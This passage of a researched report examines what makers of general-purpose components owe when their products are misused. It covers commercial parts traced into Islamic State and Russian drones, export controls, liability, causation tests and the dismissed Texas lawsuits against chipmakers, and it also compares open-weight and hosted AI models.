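# Supplier responsibility for the misuse of general-purpose components, from drone parts to open-weight AI models

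## What a general-purpose component is and how it reaches a weapon

A general-purpose component is a part, program or AI model that its maker sells or gives away for many lawful uses, and that other people build into finished systems. Examples include electric motors, microchips, radios, satellite terminals and large language models. The same motor can lift a camera or a grenade, and a model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can also help a thief find flaws in someone else's.

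Ordinary commercial parts have turned up in military drones, and AI developers now worry that the models they release could be misused too. Supplier responsibility concerns what the makers of such products owe to people harmed by their misuse, before, during and after the sale. The supplier is whoever makes the component or first releases it. Intermediaries are the distributors and resellers between the supplier and the final user.

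### Parts, weapons and misuse

Most of these components are dual-use. In its regulation on dual-use exports, the European Union (2021) applies the term to any item, including software and technology, that has both civil and military uses. Writers on AI often use it more broadly, for anything with both beneficial and harmful uses, including crime.

German law has separate classes for dual-use goods, military goods and war weapons. According to *From a recreational item to military goods*, by the law firm CMS, a product's technical design determines whether it is a military good, regardless of who buys it or what they plan to do with it. CMS adds that, in practice, the German export office often infers the design purpose from a product's first use. Many drones become military under EU definitions only when someone arms them, usually just before the flight, according to Hayes (2025) in *Tracking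 the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, a joint study with Conflict Armament Research. A supplier who inspected such a drone before it was armed might find nothing military about it.

AI models are similar. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, describes them as essential components of AI systems. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

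Diversion means passing a product to a user or a use that the supplier or the law did not allow, while misuse concerns what someone finally does with it. A smuggled motor may end up on a crop sprayer, which is diversion without much harm, while a motor bought openly in a hobby shop may carry a bomb.

An unintended use is not always unlawful. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which may result from human behaviour that one could reasonably expect. Neither definition depends on whether the use is lawful. An army that defends its country with hobby motors may be acting lawfully, even if the motor maker dislikes it. A fraudster can use a writing assistant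 for something it does well, such as writing a persuasive letter.

### From the maker to the user

A small electric motor of the kind that turns a drone's propeller is quite possibly made in China. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors as ubiquitous, and notes that China dominates production of the permanent magnets used in motors. The maker sells motors by the carton to a distributor, which sells smaller lots to wholesalers and online shops. One of those sells a few dozen to a builder, who bolts four to a frame, adds a battery, a radio and a flight controller, and passes the aircraft to whoever will fly it. Often the builder and the user are the same person.

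The maker knows the motor best and sees how many each distributor orders. It can refuse to supply a distributor, write resale conditions into the contract or hold back the next shipment. But it sees very little of what happens after the first buyer. Conflict Armament Research, which wrote the first half of the joint study, reports how one European manufacturer explained the difficulty. The manufacturer said its product goes into many larger systems across many civilian industries, passes through several distribution partners and is mass-produced without serial numbers, and that it cannot track onward sales, including online sales. This account would apply to most makers of small parts.

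A distributor sees the next buyer's name, address and order history, and can decline the order. Conflict Armament Research traced parts from recovered weapons and found that diversion typically happens after a part has left its maker, often at the distributor level. It also found that the supply chains of quite different parts often converge on a handful of large distributors, so a good check at one of them would cover the goods of many makers. But Hayes notes that the original manufacturer often holds the information that would expose a suspicious order, and the distributor typically does not. Information about a part's legal status can also get lost on the way. A maker that never trades with a certain country may not record that its product needs a licence for that country, and a later buyer who exports there can claim not to have known.

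Resellers are closer still to the final customer but have less reason to ask questions, because thorough checks cost money and a small order of cheap parts earns little. The builder can see what the parts are being made into, and the user picks the target. Either of them could prevent the harm with certainty, but neither will if they intend it. Everyone earlier in the supply chain has to act on incomplete information.

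AI models usually have a shorter supply chain. In the AI Act's terms, a provider develops the model, a downstream provider builds it into a product, and a deployer uses that product. A developer may also deal directly with the final user, with no distributor to share the work of checking.

### What the supplier keeps after supply

How much a supplier can do about misuse depends heavily on its retained control, meaning its power to see, limit or stop the use of its product after supplying it. Most supply falls into five kinds, which the table lists from the most retained control to the least.

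| Kind of supply | What the supplier can see afterwards | What the supplier can stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Accounts, requests and the model's answers | A single request, an account or the whole service |
| Satellite terminal that needs a live service | The account, the connection and usually the terminal's location | The connection, and with it the terminal's usefulness |
| Networked device that takes updates | Whatever the device reports when it connects | Functions that an update can change, on devices that still connect |
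| Chip or motor | Usually nothing about a unit already sold | Later shipments |
| Open-weight model | Download counts, at most | New downloads from its own site |

The two AI rows need some explanation. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, so that some of the weights change. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and a publisher might do so on a language the original developer neglected. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help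 with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most of them "open-weight" instead, because their developers don't release the training code and data. Some hosts offer an arrangement in between, in which customers can fine-tune a model through the host's service to change how it behaves, but the weights stay on the host's computers.

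The host is in the strongest position of the five. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. But Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, concede that a host has a limited view of what customers do downstream. A request for help with a flight-control program looks much the same whether it comes from a university or a weapons workshop.

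A satellite terminal, such as one for the Starlink network, can change hands as freely as a motor, but it is of little use without a signal that the operator supplies continuously. Suppliers retain less control over networked devices because owners can often keep using them offline. EU law now has a concept close to retained control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats a product as within the "manufacturer's control" if, among other things, the manufacturer can supply software updates. Courts may then judge the product's safety at the time it left that control, which can be long after the sale. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees this as a loosening of the old rule, under which courts looked strictly at the product as first marketed.

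Open weights rank below motors because their developer can't limit the number of copies. A motor maker also loses track of what it sells, but it still decides how many motors it makes. Anyone with a copy of published weights can make another and pass it on. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, cut off access or shut the system down on copies that others hold. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

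These positions depend on how the supplier provides a component, so the same component can move between them. A firm that sells an advanced chip has parted with it, while a data centre that rents out time on an identical chip can end the rental. US regulators have started to treat the two alike. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to bring remote access to advanced chips closer to the existing controls on shipping them. The rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

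### Export controls

Export controls require firms to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The most familiar kind is a list of items. Exporters need authorisation for anything on the EU's list, which runs from nuclear materials to electronics, sensors and navigation equipment, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Governments also keep blacklists of buyers. The US Entity List names people, firms and addresses that officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of it, and deals to which they are party require a licence. China has a comparable list, though in November 2026 it extended a suspension of its measures against 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two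 months* (2026). A third kind, the catch-all control, applies to goods that would otherwise need no licence. *EAR Part 744*, a briefing by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says this control applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited end use or end user, or when BIS has informed the exporter of one.

For cheap motors and common chips, the catch-all is often the only control that could apply, and its effectiveness depends on what the exporter knows. The EU version applies only to use in weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods that someone has already exported illegally. An exporter who is aware of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Grounds for suspicion are enough only in member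 states that have chosen to add them. The regulation also covers software, and making it available electronically to people outside the EU is a form of export.

### Liability, duty and blame

People who ask whether a supplier is "responsible" may have any of three things in mind.

Legal liability means that a court can make the supplier pay for a harm or punish it for one. A supplier may be liable for its own carelessness, for its part in a wrong that somebody else commits (secondary liability), or without any fault. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what either owes. But these rules require a defect, and it is hard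 to call a motor defective if it works as specified, even if the aircraft was carrying a weapon. The position of AI models is less clear. The EU treats software as a product however it reaches the user, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account, so a claimant could argue that a model with weak safeguards lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

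A supplier owes a regulatory duty to the state whether or not anyone gets hurt. Export licensing is the clearest example. CMS reports that in Germany, a deliberate breach of the main export rules can lead to up to 15 years in prison, and a negligent breach can lead to a fine of up to €500,000.

Moral responsibility concerns what the supplier ought to have done and whether others may fairly blame it. A supplier can bear regulatory, civil or moral responsibility without the other two. A firm that overlooks a licence requirement and ships a listed sensor to a foreign hospital has broken a regulatory duty, though it has injured nobody and few people would think it wicked. A careful battery maker may have to compensate the victim of a fire that started in one bad cell. A manufacturer that notices a sudden, unexplained surge in orders for an unlisted motor and fills them without asking why may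 have broken no rule and may never be taken to court, but many people would still say it had done wrong.

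## Commercial parts found in drones

Most public evidence on how ordinary parts get into weapons comes from examining weapons that soldiers have shot down or captured. Investigators open up a drone, photograph its parts and ask the manufacturers who bought them. Armed groups such as Islamic State make improvised drones by adapting commercial quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) or assembling hobby parts in workshops. Russia builds thousands of long-range attack drones a month in factories, using many civilian electronic parts. The warning signs for suppliers differ because an armed group can buy a few items at a time, much as a hobbyist would, while Russia's factories need a steady supply of chips, which they get largely through trading companies.

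### Improvised drones

In February 2016, Conflict Armament Research documented a drone workshop in the Iraqi city of Ramadi, two weeks after Islamic State lost control there. According to The Independent, its investigators found fuselages, wings, camera controllers and gyro sensors, along with bulk supplies of resistors and transistors. Model aircraft hobbyists might own all of these parts, but the building also held dismantled shoulder-launched missiles.

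Islamic State bought from many suppliers. *Islamic State and Drones* (2018), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, links the group's quadcopters and related components to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) counts more than 50 companies in over 20 countries, because it also covers goods used in bombs and other improvised weapons. Some of the goods had left factories in Europe or Asia as little as six months before security forces recovered them, so the group was not just looting what it found in the territory it held.

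VICE describes how some companies bought drone components while others, in a different country, shipped them to Turkey, from where they crossed into Syria. To a seller, the purchases looked like hobbyists ordering drones.

Some orders should still have looked odd. Conflict Armament Research found that a British company run by an Islamic State member bought motion-control units from a North American firm, and that an unrelated luxury car-hire company in Istanbul paid the bill of more than $18,000. The British company also ordered drone and rocket components from sellers in North America and Germany, and asked them to deliver to a mobile phone shop in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city near the Syrian border. In the same network, Ibacstel Electronics bought a small turbine engine from a German supplier, although The National reports that it mainly sold till systems to restaurants and shops. The man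 behind Ibacstel later set up a second company with invented directors and described it as an online supplier of drone surveillance and rocket machinery, presumably to look more plausible. A seller who checked only whether orders suited the customer's stated business would therefore have missed the second company, though the check would have caught Ibacstel.

Turkey appears in other investigations of the group's purchases. Long War Journal's *US terror designations expose 3 international facilitators for Islamic State* (2018) reports that in February 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned a man who had allegedly played a key role in acquiring drone components since at least 2015 and had founded a company in Turkey. In Şanlıurfa, Conflict Armament Research identified a single family that had bought or taken delivery of drone components, surveillance equipment and an industrial chemical that the group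 used in explosives. It found no evidence that the family knew where the goods were going. The investigators describe such traders as choke points because the family handled all the shipments, while each distant seller saw only its own.

These findings are based on few complete drones. The 2020 report covers the sales of seven quadcopters captured in Iraq, and VICE counts nine recovered drones with verified purchases. Conflict Armament Research warns that it gathered its cases opportunistically and that they may not represent the group's purchasing as a whole. But court cases and other investigations found some of the same places and people, so it thinks these routes were central.

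The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, includes a survey of officials from 21 states about how armed groups in their countries get drones. Fourteen states reported commercial purchases, 11 reported smuggling, 10 reported illicit manufacture or modification, and eight reported supply by another state. Nine of the 10 that reported manufacture also reported some other route, most often the purchase of commercial components, so the makers of those components can still be involved when armed groups build their own drones. States took part voluntarily, nobody verified their answers, and the questions covered attempts as well as successes. The survey shows that commercial purchase is a common route among these 21 states, but not how many drones armed groups get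 that way.

Parts are harder to trace in the recent evidence from Africa. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos from Mali in which separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate fly small attack drones at Russian vehicles and at an airfield. Videos can show what sort of drone a group has but rarely show the markings on its parts, which is one reason Conflict Armament Research doesn't base its investigations on social media images. Its 2026 digest, *Faster, Higher, Further*, covers how armed groups use commercial markets and modify drones to improve performance. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar partly to the wide availability of commercial components and partly to freely shared knowledge.

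The field evidence has a gap in Latin America. Conflict Armament Research's *Publications* page sorts the group's work into eight regions, none of them in the Americas. In the UN survey, four of the five states from the Americas reported commercial purchases, and four reported illicit manufacture or modification. But each state's answers are anonymous, and three of the five asked not to be identified at all, so the survey can't be used to trace a particular motor from its maker to a Mexican cartel.

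As a drone maker, Yemen's Houthi movement falls somewhere between an improvised workshop and a state factory. A Yemeni government representative told Conflict Armament Research and the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism that officials had seized 548 wooden propellers at the border in April 2022 and 100 engines in January 2023. Conflict Armament Research has since documented more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, which it sees as evidence of a continuing supply from Iran. A manufacturer whose product is found in such a shipment may have sold it, several steps earlier, to someone buying for a state's arms industry.

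### Factory-built attack drones

The Geran-2 is Russia's version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that carries explosives and crashes into its target. By the end of 2025 Russia was making 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month, according to Ukrainian air force figures in The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 are newer, faster models with jet engines.

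Ukrainian military intelligence takes apart the drones it recovers and publishes many of the parts on a website called War and Sanctions. *Ukraine war* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) traces German news reports about transistors in a Geran-5 to this site. Journalists have also obtained unpublished files. Nearly every count of components therefore starts with an agency of a country that is under attack and wants tighter sanctions. Reporters have provided some check by sending photographs of the parts to their manufacturers and searching customs records.

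The table gives counts for four drones. The Geran-2 figures come from intelligence files that The Kyiv Independent saw. The other two come from *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an opinion piece by a military journalist whose outlet, Militarnyi, obtained the examination results.

| Drone | Recovered | Foreign parts identified | Main origins |
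|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 from the Kupol plant | 2025 | 112 | More reliant on Chinese parts than the Alabuga drone |
| Geran-2 from the Alabuga plant | 2025 | 294 | US companies the largest group |
| Geran-4 | August 2026 | At least 98 | 76 US, 10 Chinese, 7 Taiwanese |
| Geran-5 | September 2026 | 115 | 81 US, 11 Chinese, 11 Taiwanese |

US companies account for about 78% of the foreign parts in Russia's Geran-4 drone and 70% in the Geran-5. The parts include processors, power components, and electronics for navigation and engine control. Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) gives a similar share, more than three-quarters, for the flight computer alone. Cheaper Russian drones can have a different mix of suppliers. Ukrainian intelligence linked parts of the upgraded Gerbera to eight Chinese manufacturers and four American ones (Mukhina, *Eight Chinese and four US manufacturers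 supply parts for Russia's upgraded Gerbera*, 2026).

The share of Chinese parts in the older Geran-2 has been growing. Romanenko's *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%* (2025) reports that Chinese components made up 60–65% of the electronics in a Geran-2 found in May 2025, which put American parts in second place for the first time. Shumlianskyi gives 65% as the share in May 2026, but this is probably the same figure with the wrong year. In 2023, researchers found that 69% of the 174 foreign components they examined from three Russian drone models came from US companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US* (2023).

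In RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026), Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, says that the Chinese share is still rising while the number of Western parts falls. He takes this as a sign that pressure on suppliers works. UNITED24 Media compared a drone recovered in February 2025 with one from March 2026 and found that Chinese alternatives had replaced only some of the lower-tier components. The newer drone still contained Western parts made as recently as 2025. The high American share in the jet-powered models also suggests that Russia finds some parts much easier to replace than others, or hasn't yet had time to redesign the drones.

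These percentages give a resistor the same weight as a processor, so they are a poor guide to which parts the drone could do without. A part's nationality is usually that of the company whose name is on it, so an "American" chip may have been made in Asia and never have been in the United States. Totals also depend on what the investigators counted. The Brussels Times' *Belgian and European tech uncovered in Russian drones* reports that 112 of 687 components in Geran-2 drones came from 19 European companies, while the figure of 112 for the Kupol drone covers foreign parts of all origins.

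The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and its partners found at least 672 shipments of European manufacturers' sanctioned components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025. The senders were 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong. Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions* reports no evidence that the manufacturers exported directly to Russia or violated sanctions. Smaller flows went through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kyrgyzstan, Thailand and India, according to The Kyiv Independent. Shipment descriptions in The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* suggest that traders buy parts in Malaysia, Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines as well as in China.

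*U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, 2026) quotes Vlasiuk as saying that US and European parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries. Other parts reach Russia already built into other products. Shumlianskyi reports that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 use flight computers containing Western components, which a Chinese manufacturer builds specifically for the Alabuga plant. A German-branded spark plug arrived in a Chinese engine. In such cases the chipmaker's customer may be an ordinary electronics or engine factory that uses the part in its own product, as it said it would. The diversion, if it is one, happens when the factory sells the finished device.

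### How investigators trace a part

Investigators start with a part's markings, and can usually identify a chip's maker if it carries a logo and a part number, as many do. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU found Chinese-made components in drones used by russia to attack Kyiv* reports that the agency identified one Chinese company from its name on metal mounts on a Geran. But logos can be false, and Vlasiuk told The Kyiv Independent that he estimates perhaps 30% of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons are counterfeits, or extra units that Asian factories owned by Western companies made without permission. He regards the other 70% as genuine. Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components* reports that OCCRP sent photographs to the 19 European companies it had identified as likely makers, and that two of them, REMA Group and Diotec Semiconductor,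 replied that the parts were not theirs.

Some parts also have a date code, typically four digits for the year and week of manufacture. The Geran-4 shot down in August 2026 contained a small power diode with the code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026, and a microcontroller with the code 2606. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, reports that only 12 of the drone's nearly 100 foreign components had markings that showed when they were made. Seven dated from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest, a timing chip, was made in March, about five months before the drone was shot down.

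If the date codes are genuine, Russia can't have bought any of these 12 parts before the 2022 invasion. That is strong evidence against the common explanation that Russia is using up old stock. The other 86 or so parts are undated and could be any age. A recent date also doesn't prove that the maker broke the law. The microcontroller's markings indicate that it was assembled and tested in Malaysia. Its maker could have sold it lawfully to a distributor there or in China, and a later owner could have sent it on to Russia from a country that has no sanctions.

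To find a component's first buyer, an investigator needs a serial or lot number and a supplier that recorded which customer received it. Ukraine now records every component it recovers from the jet-powered drones, with serial numbers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Many small parts have no such number. Even when a part has one, investigators may be able to trace it only as far as the first distributor. Conflict Armament Research found more than a hundred drums of the same industrial chemical at six Islamic State sites in Iraq, all with lot numbers and the label of one distributor in Istanbul. The distributor hadn't recorded sales by lot before 2018, so it couldn't say for certain who had bought the drums. It could only search its customer list, where an unusually large order from a small mobile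 phone shop stood out.

Parts are much easier to trace when the supplier keeps a record of each unit. Ukrainian investigators recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. Yurchenko learned that they were prepaid cards from one operator's brand, and that someone had bought and activated them in 2024. No chipmaker could provide that much detail about a diode, but even these records don't identify who bought the cards.

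Customs records show part of the route. They list senders, recipients and descriptions of goods, so reporters can see which traders ship a given brand into Russia. Reporters can rarely match a shipment to a particular chip in a particular drone, and parts inside larger devices may not appear in the records at all. OCCRP found no trade data on sanctioned components from five of the 19 companies it examined, including Bosch and the Austrian sensor maker ams-OSRAM, although investigators had attributed parts in the wreckage to them.

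The ams-OSRAM case, which The Kyiv Independent followed with its partners, is among the most complete traces of a drone part. Ukrainian intelligence found one of the company's motion sensors, made in 2024, in a Geran-2 that had failed to explode. After checking its records, ams-OSRAM said it had delivered the sensor to a firm in Hong Kong in July 2024. The sensor then went to a company in China, which ams-OSRAM regarded as the end user, under agreements that prohibited military use. The documented trail ends there. The Chinese company may have sold the sensor to Russia, or built it into a larger device and sold that. The reporters think the second is more likely, because the sensor was inside a servo drive (a device that controls movement) and the customs records they reviewed show no ams-OSRAM products entering Russia after early 2024. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish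 whether the Chinese company knew where its servo drives were going.

The Swiss company u-blox, quoted by Militarnyi, offered four explanations for how its components reached Russian drones: purchase before the sanctions, resale of surplus stock through brokers, smuggling, and removal from civilian products. A date code can rule out the first. Distinguishing among the others requires invoices, bank records or testimony, which journalists often can't get. Prosecutors have more power to obtain such evidence, but they depend on other governments. Ukrainian prosecutors have catalogued over 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons and sent 28 requests for legal assistance abroad, YAC News reports.

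### How makers respond

Companies usually respond to such findings by describing their own conduct. STMicroelectronics, whose name was on the Geran-4's microcontroller, told Yurchenko and partner outlets that it no longer operates in Russia and has a comprehensive trade compliance programme, but did not discuss the part or how it might have got there. Vishay Intertechnology, the apparent maker of the diode, said that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 and works to prevent illegal exports of its products, but did not explain the diode's presence. CTS Corporation, whose markings were on the timing chips, did not answer repeated requests.

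These statements may well be true, but they don't answer the reporters' question, which is what a maker should do once it knows that its parts still reach Russia. OCCRP's investigation did not accuse European makers of shipping to Russia themselves. STMicroelectronics has had more than one warning. In Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (May 2026), Vlasiuk complained that the company's components kept turning up despite calls for monitoring.

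A few companies have given more specific responses. ams-OSRAM said it would ask the customers concerned for clarification. Bosch told The Kyiv Independent and its partners that its Chinese facilities had made the spark plug in the summer of 2024 and that it had sold the plug in China. Bosch said it had investigated and taken "appropriate measures", but did not specify them. Texas Instruments, whose processors were in both jet-powered drones, said in February 2025 that any shipment of its chips into Russia was illicit and that it investigates evidence of diversion. It did not respond in time when The Kyiv Independent asked about the Geran-5 in early 2026.

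The German chipmaker Infineon puts a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and repeats the ban on every delivery note. Yet customs data show that more than 20 Russian trading companies imported its products without its consent in 2024, from wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey. The clause binds the distributors that sign it, but not wholesalers further down the supply chain. Infineon told The Kyiv Independent that only about 60 countries support the sanctions, and had earlier said that it is difficult to control sales throughout a product's lifetime.

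That description is fair, but makers can do more than most have reported doing. Vlasiuk wants them to send staff to Kyiv to read the identifying marks on recovered parts, work out which mid-level distributors handled the parts, and stop supplying them. Only a maker that keeps sales records by lot can do the first step. Ukrainian civilians have also sued several chipmakers in Texas.

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, temporarily suspended business in Ukraine as well as Russia in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion. It said it was reviewing its compliance obligations and wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. Unlike the chipmakers, DJI sells a finished aircraft under its own name, so the public can easily see when an army uses one. But the suspension covered only DJI's own business in the two countries. People there could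 still use the drones they already owned, and volunteers and traders could still buy them in shops elsewhere and carry them across the border.

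## Whether the part made a difference to the harm

A chip found in a drone's wreckage was part of the weapon, but the builder might have used another company's chip if that one had not been for sale. A supplier contributes causally to a harm if its product or conduct helped bring the harm about. It makes a difference if there would have been less harm had it acted differently. A supplier can contribute without making a difference if someone else would have filled the same order, and people disagree about whether that excuses the supplier.

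### How courts test for causation

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test applies to what the supplier did wrong, which is rarely just making the product. If a victim accuses a motor maker of failing to check its distributors, the court must decide whether the motor would still have reached the drone if the maker had run proper checks. If the buyer's forged papers would have passed a proper check, the failure to run one made no difference.

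A supplier is a but-for cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without its part. A drone with parts from 40 companies can have 40 but-for causes. It can't fly without motors, a battery or a flight controller, so the maker of each may be a but-for cause, and the other 39 companies' contributions don't change that. A supplier fails the test only if another available part would have done the same job in the same drone.

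The but-for test gives an odd result when two causes are each enough on their own. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the house anyway. American courts have still generally treated both as causes, and lawyers call them multiple sufficient causes. A drone with two separate radio links would raise the same problem if either link alone could have guided it to its target.

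Partly to deal with such cases, American courts developed the substantial factor test, under which they decide whether the conduct contributed enough for a reasonable person to regard it as a cause. Some courts use it instead of the but-for test, while Texas courts normally require both. But in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court did not require strict but-for proof in the case of a man who had breathed asbestos from several companies' products.

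*Causation in Tort Law*, by the legal scholar Richard Wright (1985), defended a test that covers all these situations. Something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions actually present and together enough to produce the harm. The motor that turned the propeller passes this test. An identical motor on a shop shelf was never in the drone, so its availability doesn't stop the first motor from being a cause. On Wright's view, a seller who says that someone else would have made the sale may be right about how much difference the sale made, but the sale still contributed to the harm.

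### The Texas chipmaker case

On 10 December 2025, dozens of Ukrainian victims and relatives filed five lawsuits in Dallas against the chipmakers Texas Instruments (TI), Intel and AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The lead case is *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*. The suits concern five attacks, only one of them by drone. The dates and deaths below come from The Kyiv Independent's *15 Ukrainians are suing US tech factories over chips*, and the weapons from Euromaidan Press' *Merchants of death* (2025). *Merchants of death* gives six deaths at Rzhyshchiv, compared with The Kyiv Independent's nine.

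| Date | Place | Site | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Rzhyshchiv | School dormitory | Shahed drones | 9 |
| 28 April 2023 | Uman | Apartment building | Kh-101 cruise missile | 23 |
| 13 June 2023 | Kryvyi Rih | Humanitarian warehouse | Kh-101 cruise missile | At least 12 |
| 8 July 2024 | Kyiv | Children's hospital | Kh-101 cruise missile | 33 across the city that day |
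| 4 April 2025 | Kryvyi Rih | Playground | Iskander-M ballistic missile | 20 |

According to *Lawsuits*, Curriden's (2025) report for the legal news site The Texas Lawbook, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies sold to third parties that they knew or should have known were supplying Russia. They did not accuse the companies of selling to Russia directly. Government agencies, journalists and forensic investigators had warned of the diversion, and the companies had failed to screen their distributors properly. Mikal Watts, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told The Kyiv Independent that sellers relied on buyers ticking a checkbox to promise not to ship to Russia. The plaintiffs claimed that buyers ordered many of the parts online in bulk and sent them on through countries such as Iran, China and Bulgaria.

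FOX 4's *Texas Instruments accused of enabling Ukrainian bombing deaths* lists negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, as the main claim. The plaintiffs also claimed negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself, and gross negligence, based on the companies' alleged knowledge of an extreme risk. They brought wrongful death and survival claims for the people killed.

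Watts compared the case to the American opioid litigation, in which he had also acted. By his account, drug distributors paid $26 billion in that litigation, where the plaintiffs also accused makers and distributors of ignoring signs that their products were being diverted. But those distributors settled, so the payments don't show that a court would have found causation. And unlike an opioid, a chip does harm only after somebody builds it into a weapon and fires it.

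Within hours, the companies had the cases moved to federal court, where they were combined into one. The plaintiffs first tried to return to state court but gave up in February 2026. According to Curriden's *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (2026), Watts said they had learned that the federal government had told TI, Intel and AMD that their practices did not follow export control law. He declined to discuss the evidence.

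The companies asked the judge, Sidney Fitzwater, to dismiss the case, and several of their arguments did not concern causation. As Curriden (2026) describes in *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*, they argued that federal export law preempts, or overrides, the state-law claims, and that private citizens can't sue to enforce export controls. They also said that Texas law does not require companies to protect people from crimes committed by others, and that the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. The plaintiffs replied that the export control statute itself preserves other legal remedies. They said the deadline had not passed because the companies had concealed what they were doing until September 2024, and because war suspends the deadline.

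The companies made three arguments about causation. The plaintiffs had not identified which chips were in the weapons that injured them. They also had not shown that any breach of export controls helped Russia get those chips, which it could buy legally before the United States tightened its rules in 2022. And companies in many countries make the semiconductors found in Russian weapons. Curriden's *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (2026) quotes TI's lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, telling the judge that "the mere existence of the chips is not enough". The judge also asked the plaintiffs how anyone would know what ordinary care required of a chipmaker, and one of their lawyers answered, "Expert testimony and common sense."

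On 1 July 2026, Fitzwater ruled that federal law did not preempt the claims but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded causation. According to Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, the plaintiffs had failed to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that the harm would not have occurred without it. Texas law requires both. Fitzwater was assessing the plaintiffs' allegations before any trial of the evidence, so he did not find that the chips played no part in the attacks. His ruling on preemption helps future plaintiffs, although other judges need not follow it.

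### What the plaintiffs would have had to show

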